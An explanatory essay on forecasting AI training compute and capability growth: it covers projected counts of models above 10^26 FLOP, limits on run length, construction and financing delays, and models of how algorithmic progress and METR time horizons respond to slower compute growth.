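Although GPT-4 and Grok 4 were both frontier models, the trend for notable models predicted their training compute more accurately than the frontier trend did. By 2025, the notable-model trend was too low by a factor of four, while the frontier trend was too high by a factor of 12. The frontier average still included the rapid growth before 2018, which had already ended.

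Forecasts of what ordinary developers will be able to train depend on growth in the lower part of the compute distribution. In a 2024 survey by Rahman and colleagues of models above 10²³ FLOP, almost half had downloadable weights, and most of those had been trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer that can afford a run of 2 × 10²² FLOP today could match GPT-4's training run in 4.3 years if its compute grew 5x a year, the frontier rate. At 2x a year, which is within the range that seems plausible for published language research, it would need ten years. A forecast based on the frontier rate would therefore predict the spread of models trained at that scale far too early.

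### How many models will pass 10²⁶ FLOP

Epoch AI's projections of model counts combine six inputs. Investment in hardware, performance per dollar and the length of training determine the compute of the largest run each year. The historical distribution of compute shows how far other models usually fall below the largest run, and Epoch AI adjusts it to fit the number of models expected within a factor of ten of the top. It then draws the expected number of notable models from this distribution and counts those above the threshold. Three of the inputs vary between scenarios:

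| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models within a factor of ten of the largest run | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The cost of the largest cluster varies 33-fold between scenarios, but the count varies only about ninefold. In the median scenario, a model of 10²⁶ FLOP is average by 2030, so the count depends more on how many models developers train and how their compute is distributed than on the size of the largest model.

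One can see why from a pattern that Kumar and Manning found. When they grouped models by size, each tenfold larger size class received about 8 to 13 times as much compute in total, which means that each class contained roughly the same number of models. They forecast a median of 14 to 16 models a year within one OOM of the largest run. Suppose there are 15 in every OOM, and the largest run of 2025 is half an OOM above the threshold. If the largest run then grows by 0.6 OOM a year, the number above the threshold by the end of 2028 is

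15 × (0.5 + 1.1 + 1.7 + 2.3) = 84

which is close to their median forecast of 81 (with a 90% interval of 45 to 148). If the largest run grows by only 0.4 OOM a year, the total is 66. The largest run of 2028 would then use a quarter of the compute, but the count would fall by only about a fifth. A slowdown at the frontier therefore gives regulators less relief than they might expect. A threshold set relative to the largest run would keep the yearly number steadier.

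Epoch AI checked its method by predicting the number of new models in 2024 from earlier data. Across four thresholds, the predictions were off by 5 models on average with data up to 2022, and by 8.5 with data up to 2019.

The projections for 2026 are much harder to check. In the median scenario, about 10 models exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027. The 2027 figure is about 10 in the conservative scenario and about 80 in the aggressive one. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of very large models gave estimates above 10²⁶ for only two, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4, and called the estimate for Claude Opus 4 speculative. Grok 4 is a third, and GPT-4.5 would be a fourth if it took ten times the compute of GPT-4, but the list put it at 6.4 × 10²⁵.

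There are fewer known models than even the conservative scenario predicts. But companies had more than enough chips to train the missing models. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 29,000 H100s for 100 days, or half a percent of what the five leading developers had at the end of 2025. The small number of known models probably reflects secrecy more than a shortage of large runs.

The median scenario also assumes that the number of notable models with compute estimates grows 18% a year. Stanford HAI reports that developers released fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024, but this is only weak evidence against the projection because of the citation lag.

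### Reasons to expect slower growth

Developers can't keep lengthening their training runs forever. Epoch AI found that the training time of frontier language models had grown about 1.4x a year since 2020. At some point a longer run stops being worthwhile, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. Suppose the release date is fixed, and hardware and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g. The value of a run of length L is then proportional to

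L × e^(−gL)

which is highest at L = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve 3x a year and hardware 1.35x, so g = ln(3 × 1.35) ≈ 1.4 a year, and the best length is about 8.6 months. On the current trend, frontier runs will reach this limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

If training time stopped growing and nothing else changed, compute growth would fall from 5x to about 3.6x a year. Developers could avoid this fairly mild slowdown by training on more chips at once, either by building clusters faster or by spreading a run over several data centres. This could work for several years, since even the largest runs use a small share of a leading developer's chips.

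Construction delays would slow growth more smoothly. In 2025 Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and deploying the resulting model. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but a new data centre takes one to two years and a new chip factory four to five. Investors want to see returns from one stage before they pay for the next, so longer projects also delay their decisions.

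Edelman and Ho estimated that OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute and that this was growing 2.2x a year. At that pace, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the lengthening delays would push that back to about 2035. Investment would then grow by an average of about 1.5x a year over the whole period, instead of 2.3x.

Edelman and Ho noted that companies can sometimes build much faster. xAI finished the first phase of its Colossus data centre in 122 days. Their argument applies to a company's total compute, and they thought training runs could keep growing 5x a year for another year or two if companies gave them a larger share of that total. So far there is little sign of the slowdown in spending, since the latest growth rates for OpenAI and Anthropic (3x and 4x a year) are both above the 2.2x that Edelman and Ho started from. Growth could still slow at larger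 scales, where projects depend on new power plants and chip factories.

Limits on spending could cause the sharpest slowdown. In *Slowdown After 2028*, Vladimir Nesov (2025) calculated that the computing power of the largest training systems was growing about 3.55x a year, from GPT-4's cluster in 2022 to the one OpenAI planned for 2026, while their cost was rising 2.35x a year. At that pace, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which he considered borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thought nobody would pay unless AI had become far more capable. Once spending stopped rising, compute would grow only as fast as performance per dollar, about 1.4x a year. Repeating the 2,000-fold increase he expected between 2022 and 2028 would then take until about 2050.

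In the comments on the essay, another forecaster argued that this was too low, because chip production would keep expanding even without a boom, and expected growth of about 1.55x a year. Nesov reached the same figure by assuming that investment rises 10% a year, which brings the second 2,000-fold increase forward to about 2045. A third participant argued that growth might instead be slower, because chips improve partly as a result of chip makers spending more on research. If spending on chips stopped rising, performance per dollar might improve more slowly too.

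Recent borrowing suggests that a lack of money is not yet limiting the growth of compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt used to finance data centres and chips for Anthropic. Anthropic announced the project when its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion. Broadcom and Google, which profit from the project, agreed to cover part of the lenders' losses if the payments stopped. Lenders also provided $4.5 billion without such a guarantee, at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the guaranteed debt for the chips.

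But $50 billion is well below the $140 billion system in Nesov's calculation, let alone $770 billion. Leading developers will also eventually run out of other users' chips to take over. Epoch AI calculates that for their compute to keep growing 4x a year after that, the world would have to more than double its spending on AI infrastructure every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers this feasible only if AI greatly accelerates economic growth.

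Earlier forecasts predicted a slowdown too soon. In a 2022 report for CSET, Lohn and Micah Musser argued that high costs and a limited supply of chips would end the rapid growth, and that the slowdown "may have already begun". In the same year, Epoch AI simulated a gradual return from doubling every six months to a rate close to Moore's law. Its median projection for the largest run of 2025 was 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a range up to 1.4 × 10²⁶. Grok 4 used about six times the median, which is at the bottom of the projected range for 2030. The general argument about cost may still be right, but it has been unreliable for predicting when growth will slow.

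### Why capability may not slow as much

Compute growth affects capability partly through training and partly through research on better algorithms, which also takes compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled both. They measured capability by the time horizon, developed by the AI-testing organisation METR: the length of software tasks, in the time they take people, that an AI agent completes half the time. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In their model,

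growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

where all growth rates are logarithmic. They estimated γ from two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which the developers used the same methods at several sizes. The value was about 0.45, so ten times the compute gives a time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

They also assumed that new ideas get harder to find, so steady progress in algorithms requires ever more compute for experiments. Under that assumption, if a developer's research compute grows half as fast, algorithmic progress and growth in the time horizon eventually halve too. In the kinked trend at the start of this section, compute growth falls from 0.7 to 0.4 OOM a year, which would lengthen the time horizon's doubling time from 7 months to about 12.

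Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's own spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. Agents that complete month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and agents that complete them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than under the simple trend. More difficult milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them happens after growth has slowed.

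The result depends little on the role of staff. If the number of researchers keeps growing at its recent pace, halving compute growth cuts growth in the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. Diminishing returns, for which there was some weak evidence in the model families, matter more. Allowing for them lengthens the delay for week-long tasks from two years to seven.

The effect on forecasts depends largely on how quickly algorithmic progress responds to slower compute growth. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms have been improving by about 3.5x a year, or 0.54 OOM. If growth in training compute halved from 0.70 to 0.35 OOM a year and algorithms kept improving at the same pace, combined growth would fall from 1.24 to 0.89 OOM a year, a drop of only 28%. In their model, algorithmic progress also slows within months, so the drop would soon be larger. A commenter on Nesov's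 essay guessed that algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve even if companies stopped adding compute and staff altogether. On that view, a sharp slowdown in compute growth by 2029 would become obvious in capabilities only around 2031 or 2032.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) gives a more optimistic answer with another model, in which the speed of progress depends on how much research compute a developer has, not on how fast that compute is growing. Speed rises with the square root of compute, so four times the compute doubles it. If compute grows 4x a year, progress at a given level of capability gets twice as fast each year. If compute growth falls to 2x a year, progress still accelerates, but gets only 1.4 times as fast each year.

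The two models differ because Whitfill and colleagues assume that research gets harder as it advances, while *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that more capable AI makes research more productive. It assumes a tenfold increase in productivity between AI automating programming and AI surpassing top human experts. Whitfill and colleagues say their forecast holds only while compute limits research. If AI systems could speed up algorithmic progress without more compute, capability could accelerate while compute growth slows.

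The growth rate of capabilities can change even when the growth rate of training compute does not. The Epoch AI Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, has risen 14 points a year at the frontier since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Epoch AI found no matching jump in training compute, and still uses a single growth rate of 5x a year since 2020.

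Companies can also get more out of a finished model by letting it work longer or running more copies. The capacity to do this depends on memory and the connections between chips as well as on computing power, so it can grow faster than computing power does. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents grew 4.6x in a year, while their computing power grew 2.6x.

Forecasts of capability, like forecasts of compute, are difficult because an exponential and a curve that levels off can both fit the existing data closely and still disagree completely about the next few years. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits METR's time horizons with curves that level off and projects a plateau in the near future. It attributes recent gains to reasoning training and dates the turning point for the underlying base models to November 2024. By November 2026,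 the frontier of Epoch AI's index was still rising in a straight line, with no sign of the plateau.
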